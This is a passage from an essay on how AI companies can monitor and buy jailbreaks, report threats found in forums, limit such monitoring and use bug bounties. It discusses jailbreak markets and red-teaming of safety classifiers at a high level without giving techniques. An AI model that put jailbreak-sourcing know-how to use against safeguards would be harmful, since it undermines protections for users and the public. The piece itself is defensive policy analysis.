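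The result is different if the company patches the jailbreak only after all ten sales, because its $500 is then just an eleventh payment to the seller. It is also different if sellers learn that the company will pay $20,000 for exclusive access, because people will then look for jailbreaks to sell to it. Buying stolen keys is harder to justify than buying a jailbreak, because the money directly rewards theft and the thief can steal more keys.

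A company should buy an attack method only when it can't get it another way and has engineers ready to fix the weakness. It should pay no more than other customers do and never commission a new method. Even with these limits, it can't control how the seller spends the money, so purchases should be rare.

### When the threat is to someone else

*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic found state surveillance operations around the world using its model, and that some of the targets were dissidents living abroad. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) reports that researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that studies digital threats to civil society, have urged AI companies to notify the targets in such cases and preserve the evidence. Companies should do the same when they learn of a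 target from a forum. Calling the police may be useless or dangerous if the target's own government is behind the surveillance. *The Menlo Report* suggests that when researchers can't contact everyone affected, they should tell an organisation able to reduce the harm, such as the service provider.

Threats of violence are harder to judge, because people say violent things they don't mean. In 2010 Paul Chambers, a British man whose flight was in doubt because of snow, joked on Twitter about blowing up the airport. The airport's security staff didn't find the threat credible but passed it on anyway. Chambers was convicted and lost his job, and the conviction wasn't overturned until 2012.

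A company can also err by reporting too little, and people may die as a result. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian user's account over violent content and considered telling the police, but decided that the case didn't meet its threshold for doing so. The following February the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has since changed its criteria.

A lower threshold would catch more people like this, but also many more like Chambers. Suppose one in 1,000 people who post violent remarks intends to act, and reviewers correctly identify 90% of those and wrongly report 2% of the rest. They would report about 22 harmless people for every dangerous one. Reporting may still be right when a post names a target and describes practical steps, because the possible harm is so great. General hostility to AI or its makers shouldn't be enough to justify a report. A second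 person should review any report before it goes to the police, who should also get the surrounding conversation and any doubts the reviewers have.

### Limits, and what they cost

Most workable limits on monitoring reduce what a company can detect, and the company should decide beforehand how much detection it is willing to give up.

| Limit | In practice | Cost in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Look only for attacks on models and stolen access | Misses other threats, which a separate team has to handle |
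| Minimal collection | Read specialist forums and save prompts and dates | Misses jailbreaks posted elsewhere |
| Deletion | Remove names after a month unless a case is open | Harder to recognise people who return |
| No linking without cause | Require a written reason and a second person's approval before matching a forum name to a customer | Slower to find an attacker's account |
| Outside audit | Let independent reviewers examine past cases | Almost none, but it takes staff time and the files could leak |

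The 2023 study of jailbreak sharing gives some idea of how much a team would miss by collecting very little. A team that read only Reddit's jailbreaking forum, and not its general ChatGPT forum, would have collected 1% of the two forums' posts and found 56% of their tagged jailbreaks. It would have missed the other 44%, though versions of some of those probably appeared in the jailbreaking forum too. That seems a good tradeoff for routine monitoring, and a team could search more widely in the weeks after a new model's release.

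The company loses less information by deleting names if it replaces each one with a code. The same account always gets the same code, so analysts can still see that one person has posted nine jailbreaks in 100 days. This protection is imperfect because anyone who finds the original post can read the name. Thomas and colleagues also cite a warning that techniques for identifying people in anonymous data are often surprisingly powerful. The company should keep evidence of a serious threat for longer, but can do so without keeping everyone else's messages.

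The ban on linking forum posters to user accounts would rarely delay a fix. Engineers can search stored traffic for a jailbreak without knowing who posted it, and if an account has used the prompt to ask for malware, that is enough reason to investigate it. The rule mainly protects people who talk about jailbreaks but do nothing harmful with them. It should also cover information the company shares with others. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, which it can normally do without naming anyone.

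An audit is worth little if the company picks a friendly auditor. Moussouris gave a useful opinion on the Fable 5 report and said the work was unpaid, but Anthropic chose whom to ask. A proper auditor would choose which cases to review and be free to publish any breach of the rules. The auditor should look especially closely at searches for journalists, activists and rivals' employees.

### Paying people to report instead

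A bug bounty avoids many of these problems. Participants have agreed to let the company study their work, and the company doesn't have to collect bystanders' conversations. A bounty can also find weaknesses earlier than monitoring can. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a bounty for jailbreaks of classifiers that the company had not yet released, so no forum could have been discussing how to break them.

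In July OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards to $50,000. But participants have to apply to the programme and sign a confidentiality agreement, so it suits established researchers better than a teenager who has found a jailbreak by accident.

The public bounty programmes don't pay for many kinds of jailbreak. OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March that excludes jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns. Anthropic's main bounty also excludes them, although people can report them by email. The company has since opened a separate programme for jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's hacking abilities. Someone who finds another kind of jailbreak may not be paid for reporting it, but could attract a lot of attention by posting it.

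A company that wants to know about jailbreaks should make them easy and worthwhile to report before it sends anyone into a private group to look for them. Bounties can't fully replace monitoring, though, because people selling stolen keys won't report them for a reward, and a bounty report doesn't show whether criminals already have the method.
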